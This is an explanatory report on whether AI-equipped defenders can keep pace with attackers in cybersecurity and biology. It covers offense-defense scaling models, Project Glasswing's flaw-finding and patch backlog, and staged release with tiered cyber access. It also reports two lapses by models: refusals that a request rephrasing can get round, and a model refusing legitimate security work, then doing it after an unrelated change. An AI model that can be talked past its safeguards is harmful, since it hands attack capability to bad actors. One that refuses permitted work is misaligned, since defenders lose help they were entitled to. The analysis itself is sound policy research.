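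Other limits of the tests make models look less dangerous. The hardened network had none of the outdated software that makes many real networks easier to break into. AISI did not adjust its setup to suit the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. Its tests also left out human help. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 built an exploit from two known flaws in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention.

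Results on real software, such as the attacks on Firefox, are better evidence than scores on a simulated network. But finding a way in is only part of an attack. Lambert notes that the Firefox exploit works only if the attacker also sets up a website and gets people to visit it. He had written earlier that, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, there was little public sign of greater harm. By 30 October, after many severe flaws had been disclosed and several hacks reported, he was less confident. But he noted that one of the largest thefts hit a cryptocurrency exchange, and that major hacks were common in that industry long before these models existed.

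Tests in biology are further removed from real harm than tests in hacking. A simulated network runs much of the same software as a real one, so a model that breaks into it has done most of what an attacker would do. Biology tests mostly measure knowledge and planning. AISI found that people without a scientific background who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). That is substantial help, but writing instructions is still a long way from making a virus in a laboratory.

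## Whether better-equipped defenders can hold off many weaker attackers

The leading companies already had stronger models by the time anyone could download one that built browser exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. If this pattern continues, most attackers will use older AI than the best-equipped defenders have. Whether that lead protects anyone depends on how quickly defenders use it, what kind of attack they face and how many attempts attackers make.

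### Next year's model against this year's

The hopeful argument relies on the performance effect, which keeps large spenders ahead even as older capabilities become cheap. Toner has heard people argue that it is therefore enough to keep the most advanced AI in responsible hands. Defenders would use a GPT-6-level system to stop hacks by GPT-5-level models, or Claude 5's biomedical knowledge to make vaccines against viruses engineered with Claude 4.

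Pilz and colleagues expect better-equipped defenders to do best in cybersecurity, where a stronger model could find a flaw and let the owner repair it before a weaker model can exploit it. They add that a company that can afford far more chips can run more copies of its model, or run them faster, so it could still have an advantage after its model stops being much better than the attacker's.

Defenders' lead is largest against individuals who have to train their own models, and smaller against authoritarian states or irresponsible companies that can train models close to the frontier. But an individual who downloads an open-weight model is only a few months behind, at least on hacking. Toner thinks the argument holds to some extent in some cases, and she treats defensive use of frontier models as one way to use an adaptation buffer.

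### What a better model leaves undone

Defenders with better models can still fall behind attackers if they are slow to adopt new defenses. Suppose open-weight models trail closed ones by 5 months, and a water utility takes 12 months to install a defense built with the latest closed model. By the time the utility finishes, attackers can download a model equivalent to a closed one released 7 months after the one used to build the defense. If every upgrade takes as long, the utility stays behind, even though some defenders always have a better model than the attackers.

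Defenders also need permission to use their tools. Pilz and colleagues point out that an AI system guarding a network may need direct access to sensitive computers and authority to act without waiting for a person, and that granting these creates new risks.

Defenders are also limited because some harm can't be undone. A hospital can restore its records from a backup, but it can't take back patient files that a thief has published or reverse a death that occurred while its systems were down. Learning quickly from each attack works well against fraud and ransomware, where the lesson can protect the next target, but much less well if the first successful attack starts an epidemic.

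A better model may suggest a vaccine within days, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of others. The attacker also has to grow the pathogen, but needs to succeed only once and in one place.

### How the balance shifts as both sides spend more

The offense-defense balance is how hard attack is relative to defense. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens to this balance when attackers and defenders both invest more, whereas analysts often treat it as a fixed property of a technology. Their question matters for AI because better tools for finding software flaws act like extra investment by everyone who uses them.

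They start with a function that gives the attacker's expected success for any amount of effort by the attacker, *A*, and by the defender, *D*. They then increase both while keeping the ratio of *A* to *D* the same. Greater investment favors offense if the attacker's expected success rises, and defense if it falls.

In their software example, a system contains *N* flaws. Each side finds flaws at random, one for each unit of effort, and the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. A flaw that the attacker finds and the defender misses is a zero-day, meaning that the defender does not know it needs fixing. As long as neither side has found everything, the expected number of zero-days is

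*S* = *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

The table applies this formula to a system with 100 flaws. The last column extends the model to 100 weak attackers who search independently, and counts the flaws the defender misses but at least one attacker finds.

| Flaws the defender finds | Zero-days for one attacker with equal effort | Zero-days for one attacker with a tenth of the effort | Zero-days found by at least one of 100 such weak attackers |
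|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 57 |
| 50 | 25 | 2.5 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a defender faces a single attacker, more investment by both sides helps the attacker until the defender has found half the flaws, and helps the defender after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. Early on, the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so extra effort gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Later, the defender has found so many that few remain for the attacker.

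They find the same pattern in ground invasions. A wall along half a border does little, because the attacker goes around it, as Germany did with France's Maginot Line in 1940. A wall along the whole border gives much more than twice the protection.

A tenfold advantage over each weak attacker helps a defender much less against a hundred of them. Together, the attackers find nearly all the flaws the defender has missed, unless the defender has barely started looking. In this model, the defender is safe only after finding every flaw, however weak each attacker is.

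The result depends on discoveries being unrelated. The hopeful argument assumes nearly the opposite, that a stronger model finds everything a weaker one could. If so, a defender who searches first with the stronger model leaves weaker attackers nothing new to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe confirm that defenders benefit when the two sides tend to find the same flaws, and they suggest that highly optimized tools may overlap more than human experts do. The studies they cite, which predate today's models, suggested little overlap but were inconclusive.

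The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that a flaw is harmless once the defender knows about it. In practice, developers keep adding flaws as they write code, and organizations leave known flaws unfixed for months or years. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that automated tools have an ambiguous effect in the short run. They expect defenders to benefit decisively in the long run if defenders can find a large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

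Some contests never reach the stage that favors defense. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor hits half the time, a quarter of the missiles get through. If all of those hit the ship, it takes an average of 2.5 hits from 10 missiles and 25 from 100. The ship cannot fix this by firing many more interceptors, because they would get in one another's way.

Greater investment on both sides eventually favors defense if the defender can cover every route an attack could take and fully covering a route stops attacks along it. Defense can also gain the advantage without these conditions. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. By their reasoning, a vaccine against a single virus covers only one route, while clean indoor air comes closer to full coverage because it protects against many airborne diseases at once.

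### When cheap models catch up

Researchers at MIT have challenged the premise that large spenders keep a useful lead at all. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leading developer with a "meek" one that spends the same small amount every year. They measure performance by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of text. They use a published formula that relates loss *L* to training compute *C*:

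*L* = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

Each increase in compute therefore reduces the loss by less than the last, and no amount of compute takes it below 1.7. Both developers start with $1,000, which buys about 10^20 FLOP. Better chips and algorithms multiply the meek developer's effective compute by about 3.9 each year. The leader gets the same improvements and also increases its spending 3.6-fold each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year.

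The gap in loss starts at zero and grows for a little over three years, to about 0.20. Then it shrinks, because the leader has less left to gain. After ten years it is about 0.09, even though the leader is spending about $340 million on training and the meek developer is still spending $1,000. The gap closes faster between people who only run models. A user with a fixed budget can eventually afford to run the best model.

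The evidence for this pattern is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap between models costing 50 cents to $1 per million tokens and the best models had shrunk quickly. When they used model size as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing, but they called the data inconclusive. They are also unsure that the result holds for models that learn from their own outputs or by trial and error, which is how developers now get much of their progress. They also make an exception for contests in which each side looks for situations the other has not prepared for, as often happens in cyberattacks.

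A follow-up, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), shows that whether the meek developer catches up depends on the measure used. If the measure has an upper limit, such as the percentage of test questions answered correctly, the meek developer always catches up in the long run. If it has no upper limit, the gap usually lasts, except when the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

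In chess, the value of a stronger program depends on the opponent. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a stronger program adds nothing for someone who only wants to beat people, though it still beats a weaker program.

An attacker targeting a hospital with outdated software needs only a model that is good enough, and a better model elsewhere doesn't protect the hospital until the hospital uses it. The defender's lead matters when the attacker has to get past a capable AI system that is actively defending a network. Fogelson and colleagues similarly treat help with a known dangerous task as a fixed threshold that many developers may eventually cross. They think the number of targets an attacker can hit, the speed of attack and the ability to adapt to active defenders may have no such limit. They caution that the spread of a capability does not by itself show whether attackers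 or defenders gain, because the two sides may need different skills.

Defenders benefit from continued gains in reliability. If attackers make 10,000 attempts, a defense that blocks 99 percent lets 100 through, and one that blocks 99.99 percent lets one through. The two defenses would score almost the same on a test graded out of 100.

But making models reliable may take a lot of compute. In Fogelson and colleagues' idealized case, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times the training compute. By the same formula, a tenfold reduction takes almost three million times the compute. The leader in the first MIT paper would need five to six years to reach that level. Real progress is probably faster, because the formula leaves out gains from post-training.

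### The arithmetic of many attempts

In the example used to argue for denying access, 10,000 independent groups each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic attack, which gave a 63 percent chance of at least one success. If *n* attempts each have a small chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is very close to 1 − e^(−*np*), so it depends almost entirely on *np*, the expected number of successes.

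| Attempts | Chance that each succeeds | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | more than 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1 | about 10% |

A defense that makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed is a large improvement if the number of attempts stays the same. But if the defense leaves a 10 percent chance of at least one success and attempts then rise a hundredfold, at least one success becomes almost certain. To get back to 10 percent, defenders have to make each attempt another hundred times less likely to succeed.

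Whether attempts could rise that much depends on what limits them. If running costs fall five- to tenfold a year, as described earlier, a fixed budget would pay for a hundred times as many automated attacks after two to three years. Attempts to make a pathogen would grow much more slowly, because each one takes laboratory work and a person willing to kill on a large scale, and cheaper AI doesn't provide either.

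How much a single success matters also depends on the attack. If society can recover from each attack, the expected number of successes is the better measure of risk, and cutting it from 10 to 1 prevents nine-tenths of the damage. For an attack that could start a pandemic, the chance of at least one success matters most, and the same cut lowers that chance only from near certainty to 63 percent.

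The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but the outcomes of real attempts share causes, such as a weakness in the defense. Suppose defenders estimate a 10 percent chance that their defense has a weakness that lets each attempt succeed with probability 1 in 1,000, and a 90 percent chance that it stops everything. The average chance per attempt is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts is about 10 percent, instead of the 63 percent expected if attempts were independent. If the weakness exists, about ten attacks succeed. Making every attempt ten times less likely to succeed lowers the overall risk only from 10 percent to about 6 percent. Checking for the weakness and repairing it would reduce the risk far more.

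Assuming that attackers are independent also hides differences between them. If ten skilled groups each had a 1 in 10 chance and the other 9,990 had none, the average would again be 1 in 10,000 and the chance of at least one success would be 65 percent. Police could then remove most of the risk by finding those ten groups. An AI model that helps only the skilled groups would be more dangerous than one that gives a little help to everyone.

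Attempts also affect one another. A criminal who finds a working method may sell it, which raises other attackers' chances. Defenders learn from failed attempts, and an arrest may discourage others from trying. These effects can raise or lower the risk, so the 63 percent figure is more useful as a warning about large numbers of attempts than as a forecast.

### Technologies that may have no adequate defense

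Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks what would happen if a technology made mass destruction easy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not keep such a simple method secret or confiscate all the glass. In reality, a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. He considers this difficulty a matter of luck.

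Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent harmful acts by individuals and small groups, and countries cannot reliably solve global problems together. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual," would destroy civilization even at great personal sacrifice.

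Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. An attack that killed a million people would fall far short of this, so small actors could do terrible harm even if the hypothesis is false.

The hypothesis can hold even if a defense is possible. A vulnerability opens when people discover the dangerous method and closes when protection becomes affordable. If protection arrives late, civilization may be devastated first, which is the problem of D and B on the largest scale. If no protection is possible, the vulnerability is permanent, and Bostrom thinks nuclear explosions may be an example. The better models that the hopeful argument relies on wouldn't help in such a case, because there would be no defense to find.

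Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A confirmed black ball would prove it, but it is hard to refute because the next invention might be a black ball however many earlier ones were harmless. The lack of a black ball so far is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, since people in a civilization that had drawn one might not be around to study the question.

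More useful evidence would show, for a particular technology, that a small group could cause enormous harm with materials that are easy to get, that known defenses fail against it, and that the physics or biology of the attack rules out better ones. Published tests of AI models don't come close to showing all three. They measure how much a model helps an attacker and provide little evidence about which defenses are possible. A defense that worked whatever the attacker chose, such as air filtration good enough to stop most airborne infections, would be evidence against the hypothesis in its domain.

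In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson replied that many people claim small groups are becoming more destructive, through weapons, germs or hacking, but that he had yet to see a data series showing this. He also warned against designing policy around very unlikely but extreme cases, as lawyers warn that bad cases make bad law. His demand for data is fair for gradual changes but less convincing for a sudden discovery, which would not appear in any trend beforehand.

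Bostrom argues that a general ability to survive black balls would require constant surveillance of everyone, and that governments would sometimes need to have it running before the discovery. Toner objects to totalitarian surveillance as a long-term answer to technological risk because it would do enormous and certain harm to prevent a danger that may not exist. It could also drive some people to violence, enlarging the group it was meant to stop.

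Bostrom describes narrower measures that protect against some possible black balls. In biology, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA for customers, so that individuals would not own the machines that make it. Controls like this do not depend on defenders having better AI than attackers, and they burden everyone else much less than surveillance would.

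## Software: how fast flaws are found and how fast they are fixed

Pilz and colleagues expected better-equipped defenders to do best in cybersecurity, but even when defenders find a flaw first, people still have to confirm that it is real, report it to whoever maintains the software, and write a patch (a code change that removes the flaw). The flaw stays dangerous until everyone who runs the software installs the patch.

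### The first weeks of Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to give selected defenders early use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had judged better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. It offered access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. According to the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

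The partners searched their own systems, while Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic reported in an update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, found 2,000, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

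The figure of 10,000 is the partners' own count. Outside reviewers checked only findings from open-source code, where Mythos Preview had listed 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six security firms, and Anthropic itself in a few cases, examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6 percent) real and 1,094 (62.4 percent) as serious as the model had rated them. If the rest of the 6,202 are similar, Anthropic had found about 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code.

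Accounts from late May give the number of patched open-source flaws as either 75 or 97, and both are correct for different groups of flaws. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes Anthropic's count for all severities, which was 97 patched out of 1,596 reported, or 6 percent. Of the 530 high and critical flaws Anthropic had reported, maintainers had patched 75, or 14 percent. Dividing 75 by 1,596 mixes the two groups.

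### Reports outrun patches

By November the gap was wider. The table compares the May figures with those Anthropic (2026) published on its dashboard on 2 November. Both sets cover open-source software and all severities.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws listed by Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
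| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers received about 3,500 more reports in those five months and patched about 530 more flaws. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear the remaining reports, even if no new ones arrived. The real backlog is smaller, because some reports are false alarms, some concern flaws that a project has good reason to leave unfixed, and Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement.

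Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, a security company that tracks software flaws, counts far fewer fixes. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he uses Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings to put the total at 217, with only 15 added between 8 September and 2 November. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws in early September, so by its count maintainers patched about 200 more over the same period. The ledger is probably incomplete, because Garrity also traced 442 entries in the public catalog of known flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed.

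Anthropic's notes on the dashboard do not explain why its two counts differ. After the May report, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that the company was asking for trust while withholding the details. But by either count, maintainers have fixed only a small part of what the models found.

### Confirming that a flaw is real

Checking reported flaws used to be a small part of the work because finding them was slow. An AI model asked to find flaws will report some even when the code has none, and someone has to spend time on each doubtful report. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how, when the company ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories, the model produced fewer doubtful reports than earlier models and often demonstrated that the flaw was real.

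Cloudflare also uses AI to filter the results. A second AI agent, which has different instructions and cannot report flaws of its own, tries to disprove each finding. Another step merges reports with the same underlying cause. Cloudflare then checks whether anyone outside the company could reach the flaw in a running system, which it considers the most important step, because flaws that outsiders cannot reach can be fixed later.

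Volunteer maintainers seldom have such a system, so Anthropic paid outside firms to check its findings first. By 2 November these firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws and judged 94.2 percent of those reviewed to be real. That share includes flaws already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The model also overstates how serious the flaws are. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had graded. Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way.

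Delay at this stage gives other people time to find the same flaws, even when no attack follows. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Someone else had found each one while it sat in Anthropic's queue, and the next person to do so could be an attacker.

Anthropic changed its approach in October, launching a free scanner that open-source maintainers can request if they agree to sort through the results themselves. As Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, the company said it had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by hand and did not have enough people to check more. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything.

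By November the dashboard showed only 3,225 unchecked reports. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the total fell because many reports duplicated the company's other findings and the company had withdrawn some others. Maintainers had therefore received many reports of flaws Anthropic had already told them about.

The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, shows how much work this leaves. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had assessed by early November, 19 were not security flaws, 6 were real but of low severity, and 9 were still undecided. One project is a small sample, and reports that skip the outside firms should contain more false alarms than you would expect from the dashboard's 94.2 percent. But the new approach does move the checking from paid reviewers to people who are often unpaid.

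### Writing the patch

Open-source maintainers took an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw, according to Anthropic's May update. That average probably covers only the flaws they had already patched, so it leaves out the ones that take longest. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

Companies that own their code can move faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's software and suggests patches, fixed over 2,100 flaws using a less capable model that anyone could buy. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to customers repairing their own code, without having to coordinate with volunteers.

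Even the partners found flaws much faster than they fixed them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that they found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scanning had confirmed another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, an Italian account of the same announcement, reports just over 9,300 patches.

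That would be about 7 percent, but the percentage is unreliable. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the partner figures come from a survey with 33 responses and that organizations sorted their findings in different ways. One patch can also fix several flaws. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because the survey reached only some of its partners.

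Donors have begun to pay for fixing software flaws. In March 2026, before Glasswing began, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others to help maintainers sort reports and fix flaws, according to the Atlantic Council. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a $35 million fund for open-source security that the company added in August. The fund consists of credits for using Claude, which can help write patches but can't pay volunteers to take time off work to review them.

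### Whether AI can do the repairs

If models could write reliable patches, maintainers would have much less to do. The best controlled evidence on whether they can comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the research agency DARPA. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams worked without human help to find and repair flaws that the organizers had planted in real open-source programs. By DARPA's count, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11 of them.

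At that price, people can afford to repair most known flaws. But the organizers knew which flaws they had planted, so they could test whether a patch removed them. Maintainers also have to make sure a patch doesn't break something else, in software that thousands of other programs may depend on. Cloudflare let a model write some of its patches and found that a few fixed the original flaw but quietly broke other code.

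Claude Security requires a person to approve every patch. Many Glasswing partners now use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release. Checking new code is the easier way to improve security, because users don't have to update if a flaw is fixed before release.

### Installing the patch

Anthropic's dashboard tracks flaws only until maintainers release a patch, and the company warns that many users may not have installed it. There is less evidence about installation than about any earlier stage. In October 2026, Poireault's magazine reported that Moody's, the credit-rating company, had found that flaws attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch. These are the flaws that organizations have the most reason to fix quickly.

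Ament and colleagues showed that AI can work backward from a published patch to an attack, so organizations that are slow to update may be in more danger after the patch comes out than before. By convention, researchers keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears, to give users time to update. An organization that takes three months to install a patch would miss even the 90-day limit if the patch took any time to write.

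Some security teams now aim to install a patch within two hours of a flaw's publication. Cloudflare thinks many of them will regret it. If testing an update takes a day, a team can meet the two-hour target only by skipping the tests, and an untested update may do more damage than the flaw. The company recommends designing systems so that a flaw matters less before it is patched. Filters in front of a program can block access to the flaw, and isolating the program's parts from one another can stop an intruder in one part from reaching the rest.

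These measures matter most for equipment that nobody can update, including some machines in power and water systems. Anthropic similarly advises network operators to take steps that don't depend on any particular patch, such as tightening default settings, requiring a second proof of identity at login, and keeping detailed records that help them spot an intruder.

Developers can also remove code that strangers have no need to reach. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Anthropic used Claude to look for such code in 25 open-source projects. One was OpenSSH, a standard program for logging in to computers remotely. Its maintainers responded by releasing a version in which about 20 percent of the code is no longer reachable by someone who has not logged in. This protects against every unknown flaw in that code at once, so defenders do not have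 to find each one before attackers do. Users still have to install the new version, but only once.

### Staged release as a policy

In staged release, a developer gives a capable model to trusted defenders first and widens access step by step. The table shows how Anthropic widened access after April.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organizations | Mythos Preview without the safeguards on public models |
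| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare | The same model, after meeting security requirements |
| 9 June | The public | Fable 5, a model of the same class that blocks most security work |
| 21 August | Business customers of Claude Security | Mythos 5's findings and suggested patches, without direct use of the model |
| 6 October | Vetted security teams at three levels of access | Mythos 5.1 and other models, with blocks that depend on the level |

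The June dates come from Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) and *Anthropic Project Glasswing and Claude Mythos and Fable 5*, a customer notice from the data-storage company Everpure.

Customers who receive only a patch or a warning from a strong model can benefit from it without being able to direct it toward an attack. The benefits could reach hospitals and small utilities that would never pass a vetting process or know what to ask the model, if their security suppliers build it into products they already use.

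Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the October program, which sorts applicants by the work they do. Defense Access covers investigating incidents and analyzing malicious software, and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply for it. Red Team Access adds authorized tests of an organization's own defenses. Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and is for organizations that test systems such as power grids and flight controls. Anthropic and the US government review those applicants together.

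Anthropic tested the blocks by giving its Opus 5.5 model ten simulated multistage cyber operations, five times each. Without access to the program, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first request. With Defense Access they stopped 46, and the other 4 succeeded. With Red Team Access they stopped none, and the model completed 34, about as many as it did with no safeguards. The access levels worked as Anthropic intended on this test. The test does not show how well the company can tell a real defender from an impostor, or what happens if someone steals an approved user's account.

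Added safeguards matter because a model's own refusals are unreliable. Mythos Preview sometimes refused legitimate security work that Cloudflare gave it, then did the same work after an unrelated change to the project. An attacker might likewise get past a refusal by rephrasing the request.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. It began releasing the model two days later, first to selected organizations and then to paying users. The public version refuses advanced security requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI plans to offer less restrictive versions through a program called Daybreak. It released its restricted version within days, whereas Anthropic waited two months between giving Mythos Preview to defenders and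 releasing a restricted model of the same class. OpenAI's safeguards therefore had to work almost from the start, and the public got the model's other abilities much sooner.

Both companies can control only their own models. In June Anthropic expected that many other developers would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would need access to the most advanced tools, but about 200 organizations had access at the time. Trusted access protects the others only if they use software made by those 200 organizations and install its updates.

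### Whether the head start was long enough

An open-weight model matched Mythos Preview at exploiting known browser flaws a little under five months after Glasswing began. If Anthropic took a month to confirm and report a flaw, maintainers took two weeks to patch it, and users took three months to install the patch, the process would take four and a half months. Users would have closed a flaw found on the day Glasswing began just in time, but a flaw found in May would still have been open in many places when the open-weight model caught up. The 90-day secrecy period alone would have taken up most of the head start.

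The head start was long enough for companies that write their own software and can update it for every user. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in a single release of Firefox, and Cloudflare could fix its own servers without waiting for customers. Browsers and large online services protect a great many people, so this is a substantial gain, but defenders were already strongest there.

The head start was too short for open-source software. By November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and no one had yet checked most of the possible flaws. Weaker models may be able to find some of these. When Cloudflare ran other leading models through the same process, they found a fair number of the same flaws but were worse at showing that the flaws were dangerous.

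Of the 442 flaws that Anthropic has made public, Garrity could find only 2 that anyone had exploited. He takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger, but it could also mean that defenders patched the worst flaws in time. We can infer little from Garrity's count about flaws that are still secret. By November, attackers had also been able to download a model as capable as Mythos Preview for only about two months.

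Defenders could have used the same five months better if people who write patches had received help as early as people who find flaws. Anthropic said in May that checking and patching had become the bottleneck, and in June that it would shift its support toward that work. Its $35 million fund for open-source security opened on 21 August, when the head start was nearly over.

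## Biology: which controls and protections could be ready in time

### How near the danger is

In biology, policymakers most fear an AI model that guides someone with little scientific training through making a virus that spreads from person to person. AISI's study of novices covered only written instructions, not laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of how AI affects novices' laboratory work, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Its 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. They had access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions.

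The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. All of them did the same five tasks, which together resemble the process of making a virus from its published genetic sequence, though none involved a dangerous virus. The researchers told participants what result to aim for but not how to reach it.

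AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the three central tasks, the study's main measure. Four of the 77 AI users completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 others (6.6 percent). AI users did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further before failing. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

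The trial cannot rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished, a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds only about a third of the time. The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and let people do the steps separately. But it understates the risk in other ways, because models have improved since and the participants were not skilled at getting the best out of them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

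SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research institute RAND later analyzed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. That makes the trial less reassuring, because developers can correct bad advice. If the novices had failed only because they lacked hands-on laboratory practice, better models might not help them much.

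Nine of the 153 people in the trial finished, too few to settle the question either way. The developers that added safeguards in 2025 did so without waiting for clearer evidence.

### Why delay needs detection and defense

Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who co-founded SecureBio, proposed a plan for the whole problem in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (November 2022). His argument does not depend on AI. He estimated that about 30,000 people with doctorates could already follow the simplest published procedures for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but he thought they could not start a pandemic because nobody had publicly identified a virus likely to cause one. If a researcher identified such a virus and published its sequence, thousands of people would gain the ability to start a pandemic at the same moment, and there might be no adaptation buffer.

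The figure of 30,000 is a rough extrapolation from the number of American doctorates in virology and related fields. Esvelt also thinks detailed published procedures have reduced the need for hands-on experience. The novice trial suggests that beginners still need it, but Esvelt was counting trained scientists.

Laboratory techniques spread to less skilled people even without AI. According to Esvelt, other laboratories typically reproduce an advance within a year, undergraduates can do so after five years, and high school students after 12 or 13. AI could shorten these times, although the trial found little sign that it had done so for novices by mid-2025.

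Esvelt expects threats of punishment to fail against people who want mass death for its own sake, and vaccines to arrive too late for the first wave. He therefore wants governments to delay misuse long enough to build systems that detect any new pathogen and stop it from spreading. He puts the price at "a tiny fraction of existing defence budgets."

Delay can come from limits on information or from physical controls. To limit information, Esvelt proposes a treaty against the experiments that would show which viruses can cause pandemics, so that nobody publishes a list. AI may weaken this measure, because someone with a model that can design viruses wouldn't need a list. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported in August 2026 that AI had designed the genomes of 16 working viruses, all of which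 infect bacteria. The work could lead to new treatments.

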